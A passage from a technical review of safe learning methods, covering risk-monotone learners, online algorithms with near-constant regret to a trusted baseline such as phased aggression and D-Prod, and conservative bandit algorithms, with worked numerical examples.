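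The abstract goes further and lists a finite set of rules as a condition under which deterministic empirical risk minimisation is monotone. This is wrong as a claim about actual error. Suppose there are two rules, "always yes" and "always no", the right answer is yes 60 per cent of the time, and the learner picks "no" in a tie. With one example, it picks "yes" with probability 0.6 and has an expected error of 0.48. With two examples, it picks "yes" only if both answers were yes, so the probability falls to 0.36 and the expected error rises to 0.528. The expected error also rises at every later step from an odd to an even number of examples. If the learner settles ties by coin toss, the expected error at two examples stays at 0.48.

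### Replacing the model only after a comparison

The obvious fix is to keep the old model until a new one performs better. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (Viering, Mey and Loog, 2019) studies a procedure for doing this. When each batch of data arrives, the learner sets part of it aside, trains a candidate on the rest together with all earlier data, and compares the candidate with the best earlier model on the held-out part. The held-out cases then join the training data.

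In the simplest version, the candidate replaces the old model if it makes no more errors. A stricter version uses McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where exactly one of the two models is right. The candidate then replaces the old model only if the p-value is at most α. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the candidate if the two models were equally good.

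The chance of a harmful replacement is then at most α per round. Viering and colleagues conclude that the error never rises during a run of n rounds with probability at least (1 − α)ⁿ. This guarantee applies to a single run, but it weakens as updates accumulate. With α = 0.05 and 40 rounds, the guaranteed probability is only about 0.13. To raise it to 0.95, α would have to be about 0.0013.

A stricter test also makes improvement harder. If the candidate is right on every case where the models disagree, it needs five such cases to pass at α = 0.05 and ten at α = 0.0013. With four held-out cases per round, it could never pass at either level. In the experiments, the strict version sometimes got stuck on an old model for this reason. The learner can avoid this by holding out more cases over time.

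The main experiments used linear classifiers on two artificial datasets, which produce peaking and dipping, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each entry below gives the average error over a run, followed by the share of updates that increased the error.

| Method | Peaking | Dipping | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the newest model | 0.198; 31% | 0.49; 50% | 0.42; 27% |
| Simple comparison | 0.195; 23% | 0.45; 37% | 0.40; 12% |
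| McNemar's test, α = 0.05 | 0.208; 0% | 0.38; 0% | 0.41; 0% |
| Cross-validation | 0.208; 34% | 0.28; 19% | 0.41; 28% |
| Newest model, tuned regularisation | 0.147; 43% | 0.49; 50% | 0.35; 45% |

The test almost eliminated harmful updates, with rates far below the 5 per cent that the theorem allows per round. On the peaking data and MNIST, however, tuned regularisation was the most accurate method, even though more than 40 per cent of its updates made the model worse. A team that cares about average error over the whole run might reasonably prefer that method.

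The test's average error across runs still rose at some points on the artificial datasets. A rare harmful update can be large enough to raise the average, so success in most runs does not imply risk monotonicity.

### One probability for every update

The strict version sometimes learned more slowly than the ordinary learner. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, raises the question of whether monotonicity always slows learning. In *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning*, Mhammedi (2020) argues that it need not affect the rate at which a learner approaches the best model.

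Mhammedi's method can wrap around an existing learner. After the kth example, it trains a candidate model on all k examples and compares the candidate's average loss on them with the current model's. It switches to the candidate only if the candidate's average loss is lower by at least a gap ξₖ. The gap is large enough to cover chance differences between measured and true risk, including the advantage a model has on its own training data.

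The theorem assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that every fixed model has the same expected loss in each round, whatever happened earlier. It also requires a limit on how far the learner's output, which may be a probability distribution over models, can depart from a distribution fixed in advance. Mhammedi shows how to drop this last restriction when the data are independent.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk never rises after an initial period. The length of that period grows only like ln(1/δ), and is about 65 examples for 95 per cent confidence and one reasonable choice of the constants. Unlike the (1 − α)ⁿ guarantee, this single probability covers an unlimited number of updates.

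The required gap can still block useful improvements for a long time. If there are ten possible models, the confidence and constants are the same, and on a tenth of the cases exactly one of the two models being compared is right, the candidate's measured error must be lower by about 0.035 after 10,000 examples and by about 0.003 after a million.

Mhammedi also proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the wrapper's excess risk over the best model is at most three times the original learner's plus an extra term. For a finite set of models, that term shrinks roughly like 1/√n in general and like 1/n on the easiest problems. So the wrapper can keep the usual rate, though not necessarily the same error at a given sample size. It may also have to train the model n times.

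The result for risk monotonicity in expectation is slightly weaker. A modified gap ensures that, after an initial period, the expected risk rises by no more than 1/tᵇ in round t, where the developer chooses b ≥ 1. With b = 2, the permitted rises after round 1,000 total about 0.001. Mhammedi originally claimed that the expected risk would never rise after the initial period, but the proof contained a mistake.

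### Exact monotonicity through added noise

Testing alone cannot remove these last small rises, because any rule that sometimes releases candidates has some chance of releasing a worse one. In 1996 Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi conjectured that no classifier could be monotone and also approach the lowest possible error under every distribution. Pestov (2022) constructed such a classifier in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*.

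A more general result followed from Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022), in *Monotone Learning*. They show how to turn any learner for a classification task with finitely many labels into a risk-monotone one, provided that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the loss simply counts errors. Their method deliberately makes each released model slightly worse than it could be, and then reduces this handicap as data accumulate. For yes-or-no questions it works as follows:

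1. Divide the examples into blocks of 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, with a final block the same size as the one before it.
2. At each stage, train a candidate on the earlier blocks and compare it with the current model on the next block. Switch only if the candidate wins by a set margin.
3. On the final block, compare the chosen model with its exact opposite, which answers yes whenever the model answers no. Keep whichever makes fewer errors, and toss a coin if they are tied.
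4. With probability 1/(2√n), where n is the size of the final block, ignore that comparison and choose between the model and its opposite by a coin toss.

The coin toss in step 4 has an expected error of ½. Step 3 ensures that the model's expected error is no higher than ½, so adding noise can never lower the error. Reducing the noise can therefore offset the error added by an occasional bad switch.

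Suppose the current model has an error rate of 0.1 and step 3 identifies it correctly. With a final block of 64 examples, the noise probability is 1/16 and the expected error is 0.125. At the next stage the block has 256 examples and the noise probability is 1/32, so keeping the same model would give an expected error of 0.1125. The chance of switching to a worse candidate is at most 1/32. Even if that candidate were no better than guessing, the overall expected error would be about 0.1246, still below the previous stage's 0.125.

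The guarantee slows learning. In the yes-or-no case, the candidate must do better by about 0.32 on a block of 256 examples, and by 0.006 on a block of about a million. The released model does not change between 597 and 2,388 examples, because the method ignores the extra examples until it has enough to fill larger blocks. With m examples, the theorem guarantees that the expected error is at most the original learner's after training on some number of examples between m/30 − 1 and m, plus a term of order √(log m / m). With a million examples, the guaranteed error may therefore be no lower than the original learner's with about 33,000, even before adding the extra term.

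The guarantee also holds only on average over training sets, so the method may still switch to a worse model on the one training set a team has. Bousquet and colleagues left open which other losses allow such a construction and whether a monotone learner can avoid the extra logarithmic factor.

### Drift and adversarial data

Mhammedi's theorem allows some drift, but only if every fixed model keeps the same expected loss. Without that condition, he considers risk monotonicity too strong a requirement.

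A held-out comparison can still help a developer judge whether the candidate beats the incumbent on today's distribution if all the held-out cases are recent, but the result may no longer hold by the time the candidate is in use. Mhammedi's wrapper compares models on all the data so far, so after the distribution changes it may keep a model that suits the old one.

In the adversarial setting, the data may not come from any distribution, so "expected error on a new case" is undefined. An adversary can choose cases so that the candidate is right on every held-out case but wrong on every case after its release, where the incumbent would have been right. Any rule that releases a candidate after good enough results can fail this way. Regret bounds still hold in this setting, but they apply only to the total loss.

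## Near-constant regret to a trusted baseline

Standard regret bounds are also the same for every option. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's bound is 107 both for the best option and for a baseline the developer trusted from the start. Many developers would accept slower learning for a much tighter limit on what they can lose to the baseline. Ideally, the learner would lose almost nothing to the baseline, however long it runs, and still have regret of order √T to the best option. Algorithms can come close to this under full-information feedback, but under bandit feedback only for certain baselines.

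### How Hedge falls behind

*Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two options. Option A's losses alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, while option B's alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. The baseline picks between them by a fair coin toss every time, which is also how Hedge starts.

In odd rounds, Hedge gives both options a probability of ½ and has an expected loss of ½. It then shifts slightly towards A, which has just done better, and A loses the next round. With the learning rate that suits 10,000 rounds (0.0235), A's probability in even rounds is 0.506, so Hedge loses an extra 0.006 each time, or about 29 in total. A, B and the baseline each have a total loss of 5,000, so Hedge does worse than all three even though none of them is better overall than the others. Adding the baseline as a third option doesn't solve the problem, because Hedge still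 shifts between A and B.

A lower learning rate reduces this loss but makes Hedge slower to find a good option. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that the same trade-off limits every algorithm that, like Hedge, sets its probabilities from the difference between the two options' totals. Suppose one option wins every round and the algorithm needs ρ rounds to raise that option's probability from ½ to ⅔. The algorithm loses at least ⅓ to the best option in each of those rounds, or ρ/3 in total. The probability must also rise by at least 1/(6ρ) in at least one of those rounds. An adversary can therefore bring the totals to the point where that rise occurs, alternate the winner there for most of the run, and finally let the trailing option catch up. The algorithm loses 1/(6ρ) to the baseline in every pair of alternating rounds, or about T/(12ρ) in total. The product of the two regrets is at least of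 order T, so an algorithm of this kind with constant regret to the baseline must have linear regret to the best option.

### Phased aggression

The paper's solution, called phased aggression, begins very close to the baseline and moves away only when the baseline has clearly fallen behind. It works with any algorithm whose regret stays below a known limit R throughout the run. With Hedge as that algorithm, it works as follows:

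1. In phase k, mix Hedge's probabilities qₜ with the baseline's probabilities b: pₜ = αqₜ + (1 − α)b, where α = 2ᵏ⁻¹/R.
2. End the phase when the best option's total loss since the phase began is at least 2R lower than the baseline's.
3. Restart Hedge from equal probabilities and double α. Once α would reach 1, use Hedge alone for the rest of the run.

The learner can safely double α after each phase because it gains on the baseline during that phase. When phase k ends, the best option is at least 2R ahead of the baseline. Hedge is at most R behind the best option, so it is at least R ahead of the baseline. The learner gave Hedge a weight of 2ᵏ⁻¹/R, so it gains at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ on the baseline during the phase.

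During a phase, Hedge can fall at most R behind the baseline, which costs the learner at most 2ᵏ⁻¹. By then, the earlier phases have earned it at least

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻² = 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1.

The learner's regret to the baseline is therefore at most 1, and this bound holds after every round because the argument applies at any point in the run. The learner's regret to the best option is at most 2R in each phase, and so at most 2R(log₂R + 1) overall.

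In a small run with two options and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret is at most 59, so R = 64 is a valid limit and the first phase gives Hedge a weight of 1/64. On the alternating losses above, neither option gets 128 ahead of the baseline, so the learner stays in the first phase. Its total loss exceeds the baseline's by 0.46, compared with 29 for Hedge alone.

Suppose instead that A loses 0.4 in every round and B loses 0.6, so the baseline loses 0.5. A then needs 1,280 rounds to get 128 ahead of the baseline.

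| Rounds | Weight on Hedge | Lead over the baseline gained in the phase | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,280 | 1/64 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,281–2,560 | 1/32 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 2,561–3,840 | 1/16 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| 3,841–5,120 | 1/8 | 12.3 | 23.1 |
| 5,121–6,400 | 1/4 | 24.7 | 47.8 |
| 6,401–7,680 | 1/2 | 49.3 | 97.1 |
| 7,681–10,000 | 1 | 202.5 | 299.6 |

If A and B had swapped places after round 7,680, Hedge could have lost at most 59 to the baseline in the last phase, and the learner was already 97 ahead. But A finishes 1,000 ahead of the baseline, so the learner's regret to A is about 700, compared with 29 for Hedge alone. The guaranteed upper bound is 896.

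### A second method and a lower limit

Even-Dar and colleagues also describe an algorithm without restarts, D-Prod. It adds the baseline as an extra option with a starting weight of 1 − η and divides the remaining η equally among the others. After each round, it multiplies each option's weight by

1 + η × (baseline's loss − option's loss).

The baseline's weight stays at 1 − η, so the sum of all weights cannot fall below 1 − η. Each round multiplies this sum by 1 + η × (baseline's loss − learner's loss), so the sum would eventually fall below that floor if the learner's loss kept exceeding the baseline's. The regret to the baseline is therefore at most −ln(1 − η)/η, which is about 1.01 for ten options and 10,000 rounds.

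Over the same run, D-Prod's regret to the best option is at most about 580. For phased aggression, rounding Hedge's bound of 107 up to R = 128 gives a limit of 2,048, or 0.2 per round. Both limits are well above the bound for Hedge alone, though D-Prod's limit falls to about 0.007 per round over a million rounds.

Keeping regret to the baseline near constant requires accepting more regret to the best option. Any algorithm whose worst-case regret to the best option is of order √T also has worst-case regret of order √T to the average of the options, even with only two options and complete feedback. If regret to the best option is allowed to reach √(T log T)/10, worst-case regret to the average still grows at least as fast as T^0.02. The proof uses an adversary that lets the leading option fall back if the learner has moved towards it quickly, and pull further ahead if the learner has moved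 slowly. These results describe growth rates. For a learner whose regret to the best option is at most √T, the proven lower bound on regret to the average is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ × √T, which is negligible in any practical run.

The protection also covers only one baseline. If a learner had near-constant regret to each of two single options, it would have near-constant regret to the better of them, which the coin-flip argument rules out.

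### Why bandit feedback makes this harder

Phased aggression needs the total loss of every option, including those the learner rarely takes, and bandit feedback does not reveal these totals. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives the example of a company that is exploring new strategies but wants especially small regret if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. Lattimore proves that if the worst-case regret to one of K options is B, then the worst-case regret to some other option over T rounds is at least of order TK/B, which grows linearly with T when B is constant.

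*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves a version for two options with explicit constants. The baseline always takes the first option, whose loss is always ½. The second option's loss is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 with probability ½ + ε in one environment and ½ − ε in another. In the first environment, each trial of the second option adds ε to the regret on average, so a learner whose regret to the baseline is at most B can try it at most B/ε times on average.

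Now set ε = 1/(22B). For B = 1, the learner gets about 22 trials to tell a probability of 54.5 per cent from one of 45.5 per cent, which is far too few. In the second environment, there is therefore a probability of at least 0.13 that the learner takes the better option in at most half of the rounds. Its regret is at least T/(330B) unless B is at least √T/30. For B = 1, that regret is about 3,000 over a million rounds.

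With two options, then, halving the worst-case regret to the baseline roughly doubles the lowest achievable worst-case regret to the other option. Lattimore gives an algorithm that reaches this limit in the stochastic setting, up to a constant factor, but calls the results "elegant, but disappointing". His proof requires noise in the losses, because without noise one trial of each option would be enough to find the best.

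For a company that sees ratings only for the answers it serves, always serving the incumbent is this kind of baseline. The company can keep its total loss from experiments below a fixed limit forever, but then it may never discover that a candidate is slightly better.

### Baselines that explore

The impossibility result applies to a baseline that always takes the same option. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by assuming that the baseline chooses at random and gives every option a probability of at least δ. The learner then gets information about all the options while it follows the baseline, and any loss from trying bad options is already part of the baseline's loss.

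Their algorithm adapts phased aggression to bandit feedback. When the learner takes an option that it had probability p of taking, it estimates the option's loss by dividing the observed loss by p. It estimates every other option's loss as zero. An option with probability 0.1 gets an estimate of ten times its loss in about one round out of ten, so the estimate is correct on average. While the learner gives the baseline a weight of at least one-half, p is at least δ/2 and no estimate exceeds 2/δ. This limits the noise enough for the learner to use the estimated totals to decide when to end a phase.

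For losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret to the baseline is at most 1. The expected regret to the best option is Õ(√T/δ), where Õ omits logarithmic factors. The dependence on δ makes learning very slow. The algorithm sets R to √(2T ln K)/δ, so with ten options and δ = 0.01, R alone falls to 0.01 per round only after about 460 million rounds. Hedge with full information needs about 11,500 rounds to reach the same regret per round. Müller and colleagues prove that some slowdown is unavoidable, since constant regret to the baseline can force a regret of order √(T/δ) to the best option.

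A developer whose baseline always uses the incumbent could satisfy the condition by giving each of nine other options a probability of 0.01, but the new baseline may be worse. If the incumbent never errs and the others always do, the new baseline loses 0.09 per round, or 900 over 10,000 rounds, and the guarantee covers only losses beyond that. To keep the added loss constant over longer runs, the developer would have to shrink δ in proportion to 1/T. The unavoidable regret of order √(T/δ) would then grow linearly with T, as Lattimore's result implies.

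If the baseline never uses some options, the learner can ignore them. Its regret to the baseline is still constant, but it then competes only with the best option the baseline uses.

Müller and colleagues developed the method for games. In a two-player game where both players have the same role and one's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy loses nothing on average, but it may not profit from a weak opponent. With that strategy as the baseline, the learner can expect to lose at most a constant amount and still exploit an opponent who keeps making the same mistakes. In 1,000-round matches of Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, the algorithm at first won about as much as the equilibrium strategy. It then began to exploit two opponents with fixed weaknesses almost as well as possible. A standard no-regret algorithm lost money before it learned to do the same. The experiments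 had only five repetitions each, and the equilibrium gave every option it used a probability of at least ⅓, which is unusually favourable.

### Unknown horizons, delays and combined choices

Phased aggression must be given a regret limit R in advance, which requires knowing the length of the run. COMPASS-Hedge, from *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), removes this requirement under full information. It starts with R = 2 and at least doubles R whenever Hedge's measured regret exceeds it. After each increase, the learner goes back to putting only a small weight on Hedge. On easy data, Hedge's regret stays low, so R stays low and the learner can leave a poor baseline sooner. If the data are independent draws and one option is better than the rest by a margin of Δ, the regret to the best of K options is of order log K × (log T)²/Δ.

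The abstract describes the regret to the baseline as constant up to logarithmic factors, but the theorem's bound is of order (log T)². If the unstated constant factor were 1, the bound would be about 85 after 10,000 rounds, above Hedge's bound of 59 for two options. After a million rounds, it would be 191, below Hedge's 589.

In an experiment on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to NVIDIA, the best single stock in hindsight, and to SPY, a fund that tracks the index. Two versions of Hedge fell well behind both. A single price history cannot test a worst-case guarantee, so the experiment only illustrates the method.

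When feedback is delayed, some losses have not arrived when the learner checks whether the baseline has fallen behind, and they could reverse the result. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) deals with this under bandit feedback by requiring a larger gap before the learner moves away from the baseline. The extra gap is (√(8D + 1) − 1)/δ, where D is the sum of all the delays and the baseline is assumed to give every option a probability of at least δ. The algorithm estimates D as it runs and restarts when the estimate proves too low. It also assumes that the adversary fixes the losses without reacting to the learner.

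Expected regret to the baseline is then of order 1 + log D, and regret to the best option is Õ((√T + √D)/√δ). Without delays, this matches the lower bound of Müller and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. But the extra gap can be very large. If feedback arrives 100 rounds late throughout a run of 10,000 rounds, D is about a million, and for δ = 0.1 the extra gap is about 28,000. The true gap between two options cannot exceed 10,000, so the learner may never move far from its baseline.

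The experiments used 100 options, 50,000 rounds and three patterns of delay. The learner's total loss stayed close to the baseline's or below it. However, this baseline gave a probability of about 0.9 to the option that was best in hindsight, so the results give little evidence of how quickly the learner would improve on a mediocre baseline.

Requiring the baseline to try every option is impractical when the options are combinations, such as all the routes through a road network. The October 2026 preprint *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* studies semi-bandit feedback, where the learner sees the loss of each component of its choice, such as each road on its route. Its algorithm, DUET, requires only that the baseline include each component with probability at least δ. For example, a baseline that picks {1, 2} or {2, 3} by a coin toss covers all three components even though it never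 picks {1, 3}.

Let m be the largest number of components in one choice, and let L be the largest possible loss in one round. The theorem limits the expected regret to the baseline to 2LJ, where

J = 3 + ⌈log₂(2mT/(Lδ))⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. In the example with three components, m = L = 2 and δ = ½, so the bound is 76 after 10,000 rounds and 100 after a million. DUET doesn't need to know T, and it keeps this guarantee against an adversary that reacts to the learner's past choices and current probabilities, but not to its next random draw.

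The bound on regret to the best choice is much weaker, because it contains a factor of J³. Even if its unstated constant were 1, the bound would be informative in this example only after about 15 billion rounds. The learner may do far better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

| Method | Feedback | Condition on the baseline | Regret to the baseline | Worst-case regret to the best option | Needs T in advance? |
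|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phased aggression | Full | None | At most 1 | At most 2R(log₂R + 1) | Yes |
| Müller and colleagues | Bandit | Every option has probability ≥ δ | At most 1 | Õ(√T/δ) | Yes |
| COMPASS-Hedge | Full | None | Order (log T)² | Order √(T log K) × (log T)², if losses react only weakly to past choices | No |
| Prudent-Banker | Delayed bandit | Every option has probability ≥ δ | Order 1 + log D | Õ((√T + √D)/√δ) | Yes |
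| DUET | Semi-bandit | Every component has probability ≥ δ | At most 2LJ | Õ(√(T/δ)) for a fixed set of choices | No |

### Expected regret and single runs

Phased aggression and D-Prod bound the weighted average of the options' losses for every sequence of losses. If the learner can split each round among the options, as an investor splits money between funds, this average is its loss. If it must draw one option at random, the bound holds only in expectation. The baseline bounds for COMPASS-Hedge, Prudent-Banker, DUET and the algorithm of Müller and colleagues are also bounds on expected regret.

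An expected regret of 1 still allows a very large loss in a few runs. For instance, a learner could match the baseline in 999 runs out of 1,000 and lose 1,000 to it in the other. Under bandit feedback, the learner can only estimate the lead that justifies each increase in weight. An option that is worse than the baseline can look better by chance for long enough to end a phase, and the learner then takes a larger risk without the lead needed to offset it.

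Some variation in total loss would remain even if the learner copied the baseline exactly. If the baseline chooses with equal probability between an option that always loses 0 and one that always loses 1, its total loss over 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 50. Two runs of the same baseline can easily differ by far more than the bound of 1.

Hu and colleagues state that DUET has no guarantee for individual runs. They contrast it with conservative bandits, which must keep a fixed share of the baseline's total reward and can meet that requirement in all rounds simultaneously with high probability.

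## Keeping total reward above a share of the baseline's

Conservative bandit algorithms only have to keep a fixed share of the baseline's total reward, so they are allowed to fall further behind the baseline over time. This lets them explore under bandit feedback even if the baseline always takes the same option. Papers on the subject use rewards instead of losses, so a loss of 0.2 becomes a reward of 0.8.

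Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex. It wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to be more than 10 per cent below its usual revenue at any time. Let μ₀ be the baseline's expected reward per round and μ(xₛ) the expected reward of the option the learner takes in round s. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

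μ(x₁) + … + μ(xₜ) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t,

where α is the share that the company is willing to lose. For Zonlex, α is 0.1.

### The exploration allowance

The exploration allowance is the amount by which the left-hand side exceeds the right. Playing the baseline for a round earns μ₀ and raises the required total by (1 − α)μ₀, so it adds αμ₀ to the allowance. Playing any other option changes the allowance by that option's reward minus (1 − α)μ₀, which is negative if the option is poor.

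Suppose that μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1. Each baseline round adds 0.05, and a trial that earns nothing costs 0.45, so nine baseline rounds pay for one such trial. In general, n baseline rounds are enough if

nαμ₀ ≥ (1 − α)μ₀, or n ≥ (1 − α)/α.

| α | Baseline rounds before each trial that might earn nothing | Permitted shortfall after 10,000 rounds (μ₀ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
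| 0.001 | 999 | 5 |
| 0 | No number is enough | 0 |

At α = 0, baseline rounds add nothing to the allowance, so a learner with no information about the other options can never try one. Prior information reduces the allowance needed to explore. If an option is known to earn at least 0.4, a trial at α = 0.1 uses up at most 0.05, and a single baseline round adds enough to cover it.

GenCB, an algorithm from *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020), applies this arithmetic. It tries another option only if the constraint would still hold after a reward of 0, and otherwise takes the baseline. At α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, its first trial comes in round 10. If that trial earns 1, the allowance rises to 1.0, enough for two more trials even if both earn 0. Because GenCB counts the rewards it has received, its actual total always meets the constraint. However,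 the baseline's reward must be a known constant or lie within a known range.

### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues had earlier developed an algorithm that controls expected rewards. It builds on UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"), a standard method for stochastic bandits. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval for each option's expected reward.
2. Select the option with the highest upper limit. This option is either good or still poorly known.
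3. Estimate what the allowance would be after taking it, using the lower limits for all past trials and for the new one.
4. Take the option if this estimate is not negative. Otherwise take the baseline.

After s trials of an option, the interval extends

√(2 ln(Ks³/δ)/s)

on either side of its average reward, where K is the number of options besides the baseline. This allows for noise with a standard deviation of up to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval is correct in every round, and the constraint then holds throughout the run.

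The intervals are wide at first. For four options and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.60 after 100 trials and 0.22 after 1,000. An option with an average reward of 0.6 therefore has a lower limit of zero for its first 100 trials. The algorithm has to count the reward from those trials as zero, so even a good option needs about nine baseline rounds per trial at α = 0.1.

A simpler approach, BudgetFirst, builds the whole allowance before exploring. If UCB's regret could reach 1,000 and αμ₀ is 0.05, this takes 20,000 baseline rounds. The cost of learning is then multiplied by about 1/(αμ₀). Conservative UCB mixes baseline rounds with exploration, and its regret to the best option is of order

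√(TKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is UCB's usual regret, and the second is the price of the constraint.

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation with α = 0.1, a baseline reward of 0.5, one option worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4. With δ = 1/T and a sharper formula for the intervals, their theorem limits the regret added by the constraint to about 5,400 after 10,000 rounds. This limit is of little use, because always taking the baseline would give a regret of only 1,000. After a million rounds the limit is about 7,000, compared with a regret of 100,000 for always taking the baseline. In the simulation, the algorithm eventually did almost as well as UCB.

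No other algorithm can avoid this extra regret entirely. If α and μ₀ are not too small for the length of the run, any learner that meets the constraint in expectation has a worst-case regret of at least about K/(51αμ₀). With ten options, μ₀ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 4 at α = 0.1, which is less than the regret of 44 that learning causes in the worst case even without the constraint. At α = 0.001 it is about 390. The bound applies even if the learner knows μ₀ and has to meet the constraint only in the last round, so Conservative UCB is optimal in the worst case up to a logarithmic factor.

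### Adversarial rewards

The constraint appears to add more regret when an adversary chooses the rewards of the other options. For this setting, Wu and colleagues assume that the baseline's reward is fixed and known. Their method runs a standard adversarial bandit algorithm whenever a reward of zero in that round would not break the constraint, and otherwise takes the baseline.

Suppose that the bandit algorithm's regret after t rounds is at most c√t. The loss that the constraint permits is αμ₀t, which overtakes c√t at about

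t = (c/(αμ₀))².

After that, the learner no longer needs the baseline. But the regret added by the constraint now grows with the square of 1/(αμ₀), on the order of KL²/(αμ₀)². If αμ₀ is 0.05, this is 20 times the added regret in the stochastic setting, before counting the extra logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could remove the difference.

### Rewards that depend on the case

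The best option often depends on the case. For example, a chatbot's best answer depends on the question. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each option in each round by d features. An option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, with the same unknown weights in every round. Trying one option therefore provides information about others too. The baseline can choose different options for different cases.

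Their algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of weights that are consistent with the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true weights in every round. CLUCB finds the option with the highest reward under any weights in the set, but takes it only if

reward from past baseline rounds + lowest possible reward from all exploratory choices ≥ (1 − α) × baseline's total.

The exploratory choices include the one being considered, and "lowest possible" means with the least favourable weights in the set. If the test fails, CLUCB takes the baseline's option.

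The uncertainty about m exploratory choices grows roughly like √m, while the loss that the constraint tolerates grows in proportion to m. CLUCB therefore needs only a finite number of baseline rounds, however long it runs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the proof limits this number to order

d²/(αr(αr + Δ)),

where r is the baseline's lowest expected reward and Δ is the smallest margin by which the best option beats it. The extra regret is at most this number times the baseline's largest loss to the best option, so it does not grow with time. Halving α roughly doubles the limit if Δ is much larger than αr, and quadruples it if Δ is zero.

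The proof can still allow about 90 million baseline rounds, for example with four features, α = 0.1, r = 0.5, Δ = 0.1, δ = 0.05, and a noise level, feature vector lengths and weight vector length of at most 1. Actual performance can be much better. In Kazerouni and colleagues' simulation with 100 options and four features, CLUCB's regret per round approached the unconstrained algorithm's within 40,000 rounds. CLUCB never violated the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, whereas the unconstrained algorithm often did.

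### Better ways to check the constraint

In practice, much of the regret the constraint adds comes from not knowing whether the constraint holds. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could check the constraint exactly, and its regret was almost the same as that of plain UCB. They therefore looked for a more accurate check.

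Conservative UCB adds up a separate margin of error for each option, even though the errors partly cancel when summed. The new algorithm starts from the total reward it has received and subtracts a single margin. For a learner that has tried ten options 100 times each, with rewards between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.01, the separate margins add up to about 320, while the single margin is about 110.

Garcelon and colleagues also changed what happens when the option UCB picks fails the test. The new algorithm takes the option with the highest upper limit among those that pass, if that limit is above the baseline's reward. This can provide new information, which replaying a baseline with a known reward cannot.

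They tested both changes on 70 random problems, running each problem 40 times for a million rounds. Every problem had ten options that paid either 0 or 1, with expected rewards drawn uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75. The baseline was the fourth-best option and α was 0.05. On the problem where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage, the single margin alone cut Conservative UCB's regret by 43 per cent, the new choice rule alone cut it by 12 per cent, and the two together cut it by more than 51 per cent. The evidence for this improvement is experimental, because the theorem guarantees only the same order of regret as for CLUCB. The expected rewards in these problems never changed.

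The same paper considers a weaker constraint that applies only at checkpoints, such as a manager's review every few days. Between checkpoints, the learner may fall behind as long as it could catch up by taking the baseline until the next one. With μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds until the first checkpoint, it could start with 100 trials that all earn nothing. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the regret bound has no extra term for the constraint, but users may get much worse service in the meantime.

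### Long runs and single bad rounds

The constraint alone allows a shortfall that grows in proportion to T. At α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the learner's total reward may be 50,000 below the baseline's after a million rounds. But these algorithms also have bounded regret relative to the best option, which is at least as good as the baseline. Their shortfall therefore grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The constraint matters most early on, when regret bounds are weak. With the same values of α and μ₀, it limits the shortfall to 5 after 100 rounds.

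A developer who knows the length of the run can also choose a smaller α for longer runs. With α = 1/√T, the permitted shortfall after a million rounds is 500, and in the stochastic setting the extra regret caused by the constraint also grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. With α proportional to 1/T, the permitted shortfall is constant, and Lattimore's result implies that regret relative to the best option can grow linearly with T.

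The constraint still lets a learner offset later failures with earlier gains. Suppose a learner earns 0.6 per round for 5,000 rounds, the baseline would earn 0.5 per round, and α = 0.1. The learner's total reward is then 750 above the required minimum, so it could earn nothing for the next 1,666 rounds without violating the constraint.

A stage-wise constraint prevents this. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) defines it as requiring the expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. The learner may take only options that meet this requirement under all the weights not yet ruled out. If no option does, the algorithm in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) takes a conservative action with a random component, which meets the constraint and still provides information about every feature.

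This approach depends on the linear model, in which a small change to the features changes the reward only a little. If the options have nothing in common and an untried one might earn nothing, the learner could never choose it outright. Stage-wise constraints also apply only to expected rewards, so a single bad outcome can still do irreversible harm.

### An uncertain baseline

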